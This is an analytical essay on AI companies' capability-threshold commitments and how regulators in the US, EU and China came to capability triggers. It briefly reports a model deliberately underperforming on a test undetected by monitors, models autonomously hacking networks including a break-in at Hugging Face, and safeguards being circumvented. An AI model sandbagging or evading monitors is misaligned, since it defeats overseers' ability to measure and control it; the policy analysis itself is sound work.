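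It later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating. In December the British government published a check on both. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that each model broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and the institute described the results as a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

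These results fit OpenAI's Critical rating, since both models broke into a well-protected network without human help. They don't show whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI made that judgment itself. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI also uses safeguards such as classifiers and monitoring, but its framework gives no figure for how much must get through before the safeguards count as inadequate.

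OpenAI also sets the pass marks for its other tests. In biology, Astra stayed below the provisional marks for Critical. For example, it scored 0.40 on predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, against a mark of 0.60. OpenAI chose that mark after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that choosing such a mark is difficult. It also found that Astra could deliberately do badly on a test when told to, without its monitors detecting this.

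In November OpenAI invited four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors can tell the public more than it knew before, but OpenAI still decides whether a threshold is met and whether the response follows.

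### When a rival does less

Most frameworks make some exception for cases where competitors are less careful. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced Astra's release. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its decision to adopt its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

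The reasoning is that attackers will use the less protected model anyway. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of misuse attempts and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60 percent, OpenAI could lower its own to just above 60 percent. Every other company with the same clause could do the same, so the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them.

A written exception is still better than rewriting the promise under pressure. It makes the promise easier to keep when keeping it would do the least good, and outsiders can check whether the exception's conditions hold. Anthropic's 2026 revision went much further by releasing the company from any promise to delay if it falls behind a competitor.

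### What outsiders can enforce

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties, with up to $3 million for repeated violations. Neither state specifies what a company must do when a model reaches a threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that replaced the ban with disclosure rules like California's.

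A company's duty to follow its own document depends on how clearly it wrote that document. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the California law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, but the group said the company had released it without the safeguards against misaligned behavior listed for that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were required only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. The relevant table mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk, but not in its list of safeguards.

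A company can also change the document, and California gives it 30 days after a significant change to publish the new version and its reasons. Kydland and Prescott, by contrast, wanted a delay before a new rule took effect. The fines are also small. In the earlier example, keeping the promise costs $2 billion, so a $1 million fine for breaking it would make little difference, and the law works mainly through publicity.

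The European Union's Code of Practice comes closer to a fixed response. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define levels of risk by what their models can do, and not to proceed with developing or releasing a model if they find its risks unacceptable. They may have to restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market. The company still decides what is acceptable, but it must send its framework and its reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office.

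Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the AI Act itself requires every company above the threshold to assess and reduce systemic risk. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to do so up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, most of the cost of the pause in the example. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe.

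## What regulators wrote about AI from their own precedents

Some regulators wrote rules or guidance for AI before any company had published an if-then commitment, and others did so soon afterward. Most adapted a system they already ran. Their texts are the best available evidence of how each field's regulators approach AI on their own, although some of the officials had heard from AI safety researchers surprisingly early.

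| Text | Date | What officials adapted | What sets off a duty | The duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US plans for changes to medical software | Proposed April 2019 | Review of medical devices | A change outside the agreed plan | A new review |
| EU AI Act, first proposal | April 2021 | Product safety law | The use the provider intends | Safety requirements and a check before sale |
| US AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | General risk management | Nothing | None; the framework is voluntary |
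| China's rules for generative AI | August 2023 to September 2025 | Content control and emergency management | Offering certain services to the public | Registration and a security assessment |
| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | National defense powers over industry | Training compute | Reports to the government |
| US control on model weights | January 2025 | Export controls | Training compute | A license for some exports |

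### Medical software that keeps learning

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and a manufacturer that significantly changes a device's software has to get another review. This suits software that changes occasionally, but a program that keeps learning from patients' data could need a new review every time it changed.

In April 2019 the FDA suggested a solution in FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The manufacturer could submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. The plan would have two parts:

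- the changes the manufacturer expects to make, which mark out a "region of potential changes" around the original device
- the method for making them safely, including the data, the retraining and the tests a new version must pass

Once the FDA accepted the plan, the manufacturer would need only record a change that stayed within it. A change outside the plan would generally go back to the FDA, which might review just the revised plan.

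One of the FDA's hypothetical devices sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen readings become unstable. If retraining reduces false alarms, as the plan anticipated, the manufacturer can release the new version. If retraining also enables the software to predict instability 15 minutes ahead, and the manufacturer wants to claim this, the FDA has to review the change first because the plan didn't cover prediction. The FDA also thought some changes were too large for any plan. A program that uses photographs to manage the healing of scars could not become a tool for diagnosing melanoma under a plan, because a mistake would be far more serious.

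The FDA proposed this agreed if-then rule for AI, with limits set in advance, more than four years before Anthropic's policy. An AI company's commitment adds safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, whereas the FDA's plan spares the manufacturer a review as long as the software stays inside the limits. The plan also covers only the manufacturer's stated use for the software, so the FDA would want to know whether the scar program could still assess scars but would have no reason to test it for abilities that nobody planned to sell.

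The FDA built the proposal almost entirely from its own rules and international guidance on medical software. It had already tried reviewing such plans for some genetic sequencing tests. According to JD Supra (2019), manufacturers, industry associations and others submitted more than 100 comments, largely urging the FDA to align with standards industry was already developing. Nothing in the proposal suggests that AI safety researchers contributed to it.

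Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA finished its guidance on them for AI two years later, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). In the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA also asks manufacturers to assess the effects of the changes they plan.

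### Europe's 2021 proposal

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021. EU law already required makers of toys, lifts, machinery and many other products to show that their products met safety requirements before selling them, and the Commission applied the same method to AI. The first aim in the opening recital is to improve the EU's internal market (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, 2021).

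Most duties depended on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its purpose was on a list covering eight areas, including hiring, education, credit and border control. The provider then had to manage the risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and confirm before sale that the system met the requirements. The Commission proposed to ban a few uses, such as some forms of social scoring by governments.

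Under these rules, a language model would have been high-risk in a program that ranked job applicants but subject to almost no duties in one that suggested recipes. Being able to explain how to make a nerve agent would not have changed its status, because nobody would have marketed it for that purpose. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a general-purpose model, ten months earlier.

The Commission did propose that providers of high-risk systems test them against "probabilistic thresholds" that the providers had defined in advance. But the thresholds had to suit the system's intended purpose, so the tests would have shown whether the hiring program did its job properly. As in the FDA's scheme, a system that kept learning would not have needed a new assessment for changes that the provider had planned and documented at the start. The Commission may have taken this idea from the FDA, whose paper was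 by then two years old.

AI safety researchers had some access to the process. The Commission received 1,215 responses to its earlier consultation, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), and some came from organizations concerned with long-term risks from AI. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of two such organizations, sat on the Commission's 52-member expert group, whose ethics guidelines shaped the requirements. The proposal still did not include a capability trigger.

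The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a revision from November 2021, mentioned general-purpose systems but excluded them from the EU's AI rules unless someone supplied them for a use that the rules covered. The duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and the compute threshold that now triggers them, date from later negotiations.

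### A framework without thresholds

Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, to write a framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST released the framework on January 26, 2023, and described it as voluntary guidance written in close collaboration with outsiders (NIST, 2023).

NIST took its basic concepts from general risk management, including ISO 31000, an international standard for organizations of any kind. Risk combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. Each organization decides how much risk it will accept, because the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), an extract from the framework, explains why a numerical limit would have been hard to set. Experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risks, and laboratory results may differ from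 results in real use.

The same extract comes close to a commitment to pause. If an AI system presents unacceptable risk, for example because "catastrophic risks are present", NIST advises organizations to safely stop developing and deploying it until they can manage the risks. Pausing is the strongest response in any AI company's framework, and NIST published it eight months before Anthropic did. But of the six parts of a trigger regime, NIST makes only the response clear. It doesn't explain how an organization would find out that a catastrophic risk was present, who would decide, or how near the danger would have to be.

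It is unclear whether NIST would have written even this passage on its own. In June 2022, while NIST was still drafting, Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and two colleagues published guidance on catastrophic AI risks, meant partly for the framework. NIST also held workshops and invited comments on its drafts, so the advice to stop may have come from its general approach to risk, from safety researchers or from both.

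### The US order and its two definitions

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, which appears in the government's official journal as Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is the first of these texts to define AI models by dangerous capabilities. It covers any "dual-use foundation model", a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gives three examples of such abilities:

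- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets
- evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment

A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. Anthropic's 2023 policy took the same approach to models trained to refuse harmful requests.

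But officials couldn't use this definition to decide who had to report, because they would have needed the test results first. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions and provided interim thresholds. Developers had to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could reach 10^20 operations per second and had sufficiently fast connections.

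Running at its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster at the reporting limit would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach 10^26 operations, and about 17 minutes to reach the biological limit. The lower number for biology shows that officials were using compute as a stand-in for danger and lowering the limit where they thought a smaller model could do harm.

The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to require developers to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. Until NIST had written guidance for those tests, the reports had to include any results on biological weapons, software flaws, influencing events and self-replication. The order had a capability definition, a compute trigger and a reporting duty,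 but no rule linking a tested capability to a safeguard, so a bad result did not require the developer to do anything further.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department moved to make the reports permanent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed collecting them every quarter and kept 10^26 as the general threshold for models. The reports were to cover tests for dangerous capabilities, according to WorldECR's *Commerce proposes new rules to monitor advanced AI capabilities* (2024). The Bureau had not finished the rule when President Trump canceled the order on January 20, 2025.

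The order is weak evidence of what officials would have written on their own. It appeared six weeks after Anthropic's policy and more than three months after seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for similar dangers. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, many of them AI governance and safety researchers, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. Three of the paper's four examples of dangerous capabilities match those in the order, and the wording on evading human control is nearly identical. The order also directs agencies to consult AI laboratories and outside evaluators when they assess dangerous capabilities.

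### A license for model weights

In January 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of software for training neural networks to pick out objects in satellite and aerial images. The Bureau identified the software by a list of technical features, such as an interface for marking objects, and did not require anyone to test how dangerous a program was. The rule is probably a better example of what export officials write unaided than anything they wrote after 2023.

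On January 13, 2025, the Bureau announced a much broader rule, which included what Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) calls the first export controls on AI model weights. They applied to models trained with 10^26 operations or more, the same number as in the 2023 order. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes three main exceptions:

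- Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export weights without a license to most places.
- Weights that anyone could already download were exempt.
- A closed model was also exempt if it was less powerful than the best model with published weights, even if it was above 10^26.

Goodman and colleagues had argued that a limit on computers is pointless once buyers can get the same thing elsewhere, and the last exception applied that reasoning to models. The effective limit would have risen whenever someone published a stronger model.

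Companies had until May 15 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before, the Commerce Department announced that it would cancel the rule and not enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites the burden on American companies and damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule ranked in a second tier. Neither reason concerns whether compute was the right measure for model weights.

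President Trump's June 2026 order encourages developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release and rules out any licensing requirement, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the order he had canceled.

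### China's emergency rules

China approached AI risk partly through disaster management. Its Emergency Response Law sets out four phases for handling any emergency: preparing, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new national plan in February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI, which sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity.

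Those levels grade an incident by its severity, so the guide mostly deals with how to respond after something has gone wrong. China also has a separate check before release, which comes from its control of online content. Since August 2023, anyone offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people has had to register it and pass a security assessment. A 2025 standard covers 31 risks, mostly harmful content, discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers.

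Zhang and colleagues argue that frontier safety frameworks could fit into the first two phases of the emergency system. The table separates what they found in China's rules from what they want to add.

| Subject | Already in the rules | What Zhang and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Company documents | Records on training data and labeling, and a plan for monitoring the service | A framework with several capability thresholds above the current model's level, and safeguards for each |
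| Tests before release | An assessment against the 31 risks | Tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons |
| Monitoring | Automated checks on what users ask and what the model answers | Repeated tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Registration | Approval after the existing assessment | Approval only with a framework in place and the new tests passed |

The numerical standards in China's 2025 rules do not show that regulators are willing to impose capability-based requirements, as has been claimed. The February 2024 version of the requirements tested how a model behaves. At least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 answers had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. A model that knew how to make a pathogen and reliably refused to explain it would pass these tests, but it would have counted as dangerous under the US order.

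The 2024 version did ask developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test to these risks, and they are not among the 31 risks. Zhang and colleagues see the request as a precedent for their proposal. It shows that the committee had considered the dangers, though it had not turned any of them into a trigger.

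They also compare capability tests to China's earthquake warning network. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because such networks are observed-hazard triggers with a very short lead time. They detect an earthquake that has already begun and warn people before the strongest shaking arrives. A capability test is supposed to work before anything has happened, and the emergency system offered no precedent for that.

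The proposed additions come from outside that system. Zhang and colleagues describe frontier safety frameworks as a product of Western industry practice. Two of the six had support from organizations that fund work on AI risk, the ERA Fellowship and GovAI. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, released a similar Chinese framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. It is not a government rule. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a framework by December 2025.

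Chinese officials were also in contact with people worried about catastrophic risks before the 2025 plan. In September 2024 Xue Lan, who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, joined an international group of scientists in calling on governments to prepare for AI emergencies. Although the four phases are China's own, the idea of applying them to AI may have come from abroad.

### How much the dates can show

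The FDA's 2019 paper is the clearest case of a regulator drawing on its own precedents to write about AI, and the European Commission's 2021 proposal is a fairly clear one. By 2023, officials, companies and safety researchers were meeting regularly and reading each other's drafts, so a capability definition in a later text could have come from any of them. Companies also borrowed from older risk fields, as when Anthropic used the structure of biosafety levels.

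The earlier texts have a different weakness. The FDA was writing about programs that each did one medical job, and in 2021 most AI products still had a single purpose. Officials may have left out capability triggers because they saw little need for them, rather than because their tradition couldn't have produced them. GPT-3 was a warning that this would change, but it was not good enough at anything dangerous to make officials consider such triggers.

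Published texts also do not fully show who influenced them. Consultation responses and lists of committee members are often public, but informal advice and early drafts usually are not. A missing acknowledgment is therefore only modest evidence that safety researchers had no part in a text. Wording close to the researchers' own, as in the 2023 order, is better evidence that they did.

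## Would regulators have reached capability triggers without AI safety researchers?

An obligation triggered by a model's tested capabilities combines five elements. Before 2023, regulators were using all five in other fields but had applied only some of them to AI.

| Element | Who already used it | Had regulators applied it to AI before 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional form: if X, then Y | Bank and nuclear regulators | Yes. The FDA proposed it in 2019 for medical software that keeps learning |
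| Graded levels | Biosafety officials; nuclear regulators | Yes, for uses. The European Commission proposed banned, high-risk and lightly regulated uses in 2021 |
| Capability as the thing watched | Dual-use reviewers, who ask what an experiment could produce | No |
| Testing before harm | Drug regulators; the Federal Reserve | Partly. The FDA and the Commission wanted tests of whether a product did its stated job |
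| Halting as the response | Nuclear regulators; NIH | Barely. The Commission's proposal would have let authorities pull a risky product from the market, and NIST's advice to stop came in January 2023 |

"Capability" here means anything a model can do, including things its developer never meant to sell. Dual-use reviewers had judged experiments in a similar way since 2012, counting a project if a dangerous result was foreseeable, even if nobody wanted it. Officials writing about AI instead focused on the product's intended use.

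China's 2023 rules are only an apparent exception. They apply to models with "public opinion or social mobilization capabilities", as Zhang and colleagues translate the phrase, but this means a service's influence over the public, which an official can judge without testing the model for any skill. Chinese regulators had used the same phrase since 2018 for online forums and similar services.

### The case that they would have

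Biologists had already combined the elements of a capability trigger. If an official had replaced "experiment" with "training run" in the 2012 dual-use policy, reviewers would have asked whether a model could reasonably be expected to help someone make a weapon, whether a person could directly misuse that help, and what safeguards would reduce the risk. These questions make up a large part of Anthropic's 2023 policy, which also includes a schedule of tests. NIH also set a measured threshold when it required EcoHealth to stop work if its viruses exceeded a tenfold growth limit.

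Biology officials had little power over AI companies because they enforced dual-use review mainly through federal research money, which those companies didn't need. They also showed little interest in extending the review, since the July 2026 policy still mostly exempts purely computational research.

Scholars of general AI policy also made a similar proposal. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) called for a "blueprint" that maps conditions, such as specific model capabilities or demonstrated harms, to candidate policy responses. Its 17 authors included Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for doubting predictions of AI catastrophe. Much like Karnofsky, they reasoned that people who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on what to do if it appears.

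They also wanted an early warning system in which developers and others would test models in the laboratory for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biochemical weapons, and monitor misuse after release. They saw no solid evidence behind the compute thresholds in the American executive order and the EU's AI Act. In 2025 Bommasani and most of these colleagues pointed to fiscal, climate and disaster policy as fields that already use if-then rules.

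They probably did not reach the idea independently. Their proposal came a year after Anthropic's policy and 11 days after Karnofsky's paper on if-then commitments. The newsletter Transformer noted a "striking resemblance" between the two and credited METR, Christiano, Karnofsky and the British government with pioneering the approach. One of Bommasani's coauthors, Dawn Song, had also helped write the October 2023 paper calling on companies to plan for "red-line capabilities". The proposal is better evidence that the idea appealed to people outside the AI safety community than that they would have thought of it themselves.

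The proposal was also only an outline. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) calls its milestones "unworkably vague" and points out that existing reports already reasonably met them. One of those milestones was the blueprint, and nobody had specified its capabilities, thresholds or responses.

The next year, mainstream policy advisers accepted that governments could act before harm occurred. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor requested after vetoing an AI safety bill, counts modeling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, along with observed harms.

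The best evidence that regulators would have reached capability triggers on their own comes from the Trump administration, which had canceled its predecessor's AI order. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit complicated software flaws. Companies with early access warned that it could endanger critical infrastructure. On June 2 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs the head of the National Security Agency to use classified tests to set a threshold for a model's cyber capabilities, which determines which models the order's voluntary 30-day early access covers. An earlier draft had asked for up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

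The order sets a capability trigger, and it came less than two months after Mythos, the model that prompted it. The Congressional Research Service compares the trigger with the controls on sensors and lasers, which have both civilian and military uses. But officials learned about Mythos because Anthropic had tested it for such abilities and announced the results, a practice that grew partly out of AI safety research. The order provides only for voluntary access when a model reaches the threshold, and it requires neither safeguards nor a halt.

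### The case that they would not have

Official texts written before the companies' commitments tied duties to uses or inputs, and trigger regimes in most fields have followed a disaster. In early 2023, regulators also had no way to measure a general-purpose model's dangerous capabilities, because no agency had a set of tests for them.

Regulators had not caught up by 2026. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organizations would do the technical work of building the NSA's tests. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, wrote that neither the government nor outside testers were ready to evaluate models at scale before release. They describe the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, as the government's deepest source of AI expertise. The center began as the US AI Safety Institute, where Paul Christiano was head of AI safety in 2024.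 So even the government's own ability to test models came partly from AI safety researchers.

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department hurriedly ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for everyone. Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that the government gave the company no specific details of its concern. According to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the risk was no different from that of other models already on the market.

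The department probably relied on an old power under export-control law to inform a company privately that it needs a license. It had used this power fairly regularly for chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on June 30. By then Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity, according to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026).

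So officials who drew on an existing regime did eventually order a halt, but without the rest of a trigger, since they published no threshold, no test and no condition for lifting the order. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complained of a "total lack of rules" for turning a model off. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, adds that the administration had earlier dropped a scheme for collecting developers' test results that was meant to reveal such risks. Officials had had nearly three years to copy the companies' published frameworks before they ordered the halt.

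Other officials looked to a different precedent. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, called for oversight like the FDA's, in which a developer would have to prove a model safe before release. Under that approach, every new model needs approval whatever it can do, so regulators don't have to decide in advance which capability triggers which safeguard. Officials working from their own experience might well have chosen licensing instead of capability triggers.

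### When an official reacting to harm would have acted

The events of 2026 allow a rough estimate of how long officials would have waited if nobody had proposed acting earlier. Apart from the June order, the response dates below are inferred by assuming that officials would respond to AI about as quickly as they did to past events in other fields. The NRC issued its order on fuel-pool gauges one year after the Fukushima accident, and the revised health regulations came four years after the SARS outbreak.

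| What officials wait for | When it happened | When a rule would follow | Time after Anthropic's 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer reports a dangerous capability | April 2026 | June 2026 (the actual order) | Nearly 3 years |
| A model breaks into another company's systems | July 2026 | Mid-2027, at the speed of the Fukushima response | Nearly 4 years |
| The same break-in | July 2026 | Mid-2030, at the speed of the SARS response | Nearly 7 years |
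| Someone uses AI to carry out a biological attack | No publicly known case | No rule yet | – |

The break-in by an OpenAI model at Hugging Face was minor compared with Fukushima or SARS, so officials who needed a disaster might still be waiting. The dates could also be too late, because the June 12 order shows that a government can halt a model within days once it is alarmed, though writing a rule that companies could plan around would take longer.

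Cybersecurity is also the easiest risk for officials to handle by waiting. A model that finds software flaws is useful to security companies, so its abilities would have become obvious in ordinary use even if nobody had tested for them. A developer has much less reason to advertise that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that defenders can patch software within weeks, while vaccines and stockpiles take much longer to prepare. Early commitments on biological weapons are therefore harder to replace with a quick reaction, and no event has yet shown how much time they gained.

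### The middle view

Safety researchers may have changed when people acted and what they measured, while the if-then form already existed. This fits the evidence better than a plain yes or no. Of the five elements, capability is the only one that no regulator had applied to AI before 2023. In cybersecurity, companies made their first commitments nearly three years before the first American capability threshold.

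But this account gives AI safety researchers slightly too little credit. They also worked on the tests needed to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The FDA's plan also differs somewhat from a capability trigger, because it spares a manufacturer a review instead of adding duties when a developer crosses a limit. Regulators already had rules that add duties at a limit in nuclear power and banking, but nobody had yet applied them to AI.

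AI safety researchers also deserve less credit if officials would have adopted capability triggers anyway once general-purpose models became impressive. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and many officials began thinking seriously about such models only in 2023, when safety researchers were already advising them. Officials spent almost no time considering these models without that advice, so we can't observe what they would have done alone.

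### Problems with judging what would have happened

The question is only manageable if one assumes that the same models were built but nobody proposed if-then commitments. Removing all AI safety researchers from history might change the models too. Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper that introduced the training method later used for ChatGPT, in which people choose between a model's answers, and former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety founded Anthropic. Without these researchers, ChatGPT might have appeared later and Mythos might not exist, which would also change when the harms occurred.

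In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries, including calculus, that two or more people had made independently. Someone else would probably have come up with capability triggers if they were a natural next step, but the list can't be used to estimate how often a second group reaches the same idea, because it leaves out every idea that only one group had.

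The better test is whether anyone arrived at capability triggers for AI without contact with the first group. Zhang and colleagues write that jurisdictions outside China are "independently reaching similar conclusions". Their main examples, the EU's Code of Practice and the laws in California and New York, all came after the companies' frameworks and require similar documents. In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, seventeen Chinese companies promised to test their models before release and throughout their use, but Zhang and colleagues report no capability thresholds in those promises.

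In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those who thought they knew the ending judged it more likely than the others did. Anyone who finds a precedent for each part of an existing policy similarly risks overestimating, in hindsight, how likely the policy was, because nearly every policy has precedents if it is divided into small enough parts.

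A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an official in 2023 had a 90 percent chance of including each of the four familiar elements, and a 20 percent chance of choosing capability as the thing to watch. If the choices were independent, the chance of getting all five would be:

0.9^4 × 0.2 ≈ 0.13

The choices would not be fully independent, since an official who started from dual-use review would adopt several elements together. Even then, the chance of adopting all five could not exceed 20 percent, the chance of the least likely one, despite good precedents for the other four.

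Part of the disagreement is over who counts as an AI safety researcher. Amodei trained as a biophysicist. Open Philanthropy, which paid for Karnofsky's case studies, funded work on both AI safety and biosecurity. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm that had studied the risks of pathogen research for the US government, tested Anthropic's chatbot for biological risks in 2023. An older risk field helped bring capability triggers to AI if these people and organizations count as biosecurity specialists, but not if they count as AI safety researchers.

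Karnofsky and METR helped develop if-then commitments, and Anthropic benefits from being known as the first company to adopt them, so all three have an interest in who gets credit for the idea. People who trace it to older institutions may also have an interest. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require frontier safety frameworks, and officials are more likely to accept a foreign idea if it seems to complete a system they already have. Dated documents are more reliable than either group's account, though they don't record private conversations.

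### The view that researchers made things worse

Some critics think this influence did harm. SaferAI makes the milder criticism that companies never stated how much risk they would accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) goes further, arguing that societies settled how much risk to tolerate from nuclear and defense systems during the Cold War, and that AI technologists are now weakening those limits. On this view, regulators left to themselves would have applied ordinary licensing or existing risk limits to AI, and the companies' thresholds gave them a reason not to.

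The critics have a point about the laws that followed. California requires developers to follow thresholds they wrote themselves, which would be very odd for aircraft or drugs. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back but wrote in *After Mythos* that such choices "do not constitute a governance scheme". It recommended independent oversight before release, as well as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Aviation and energy regulators already rely on safety cases.

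Part of the reply is that licensing was never close, at least in the United States. Trump's June order rules out mandatory licensing, and a month later his departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said there would be no "FDA for AI", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that in September the vice president presented another order and an agreement with AI companies as proof that the administration prefers working with them to regulating them. Without the companies' frameworks, no rule at all was more likely than licensing. Safety researchers also did not all favor company-written rules. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) discussed licensing as an option, and METR said company policies were no substitute for regulation.

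Outsiders also have trouble judging the threshold that the government did write. The NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the term "covered frontier model" has no public definition, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out. The paper suggests that independent, federally funded research centers do the assessments. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by mid-September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Few people can argue about whether a model meets the NSA's threshold, whereas anyone can read OpenAI's definition of a Critical model and argue about whether Astra met it.

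Karnofsky (2024) defends the companies' thresholds on different grounds in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He points out that the NRC's risk assessments cover only events that could damage a reactor's core, and that the FDA tests a drug against health indicators chosen in advance. The risks of AI are broader and vaguer, and understanding them equally well could take decades. In the meantime, he argues, the alternative to rough commitments is mostly to do nothing. He wants companies to publish early versions and improve them, as they do with their products. A legislature can't easily work this way, because every revision means another political fight.

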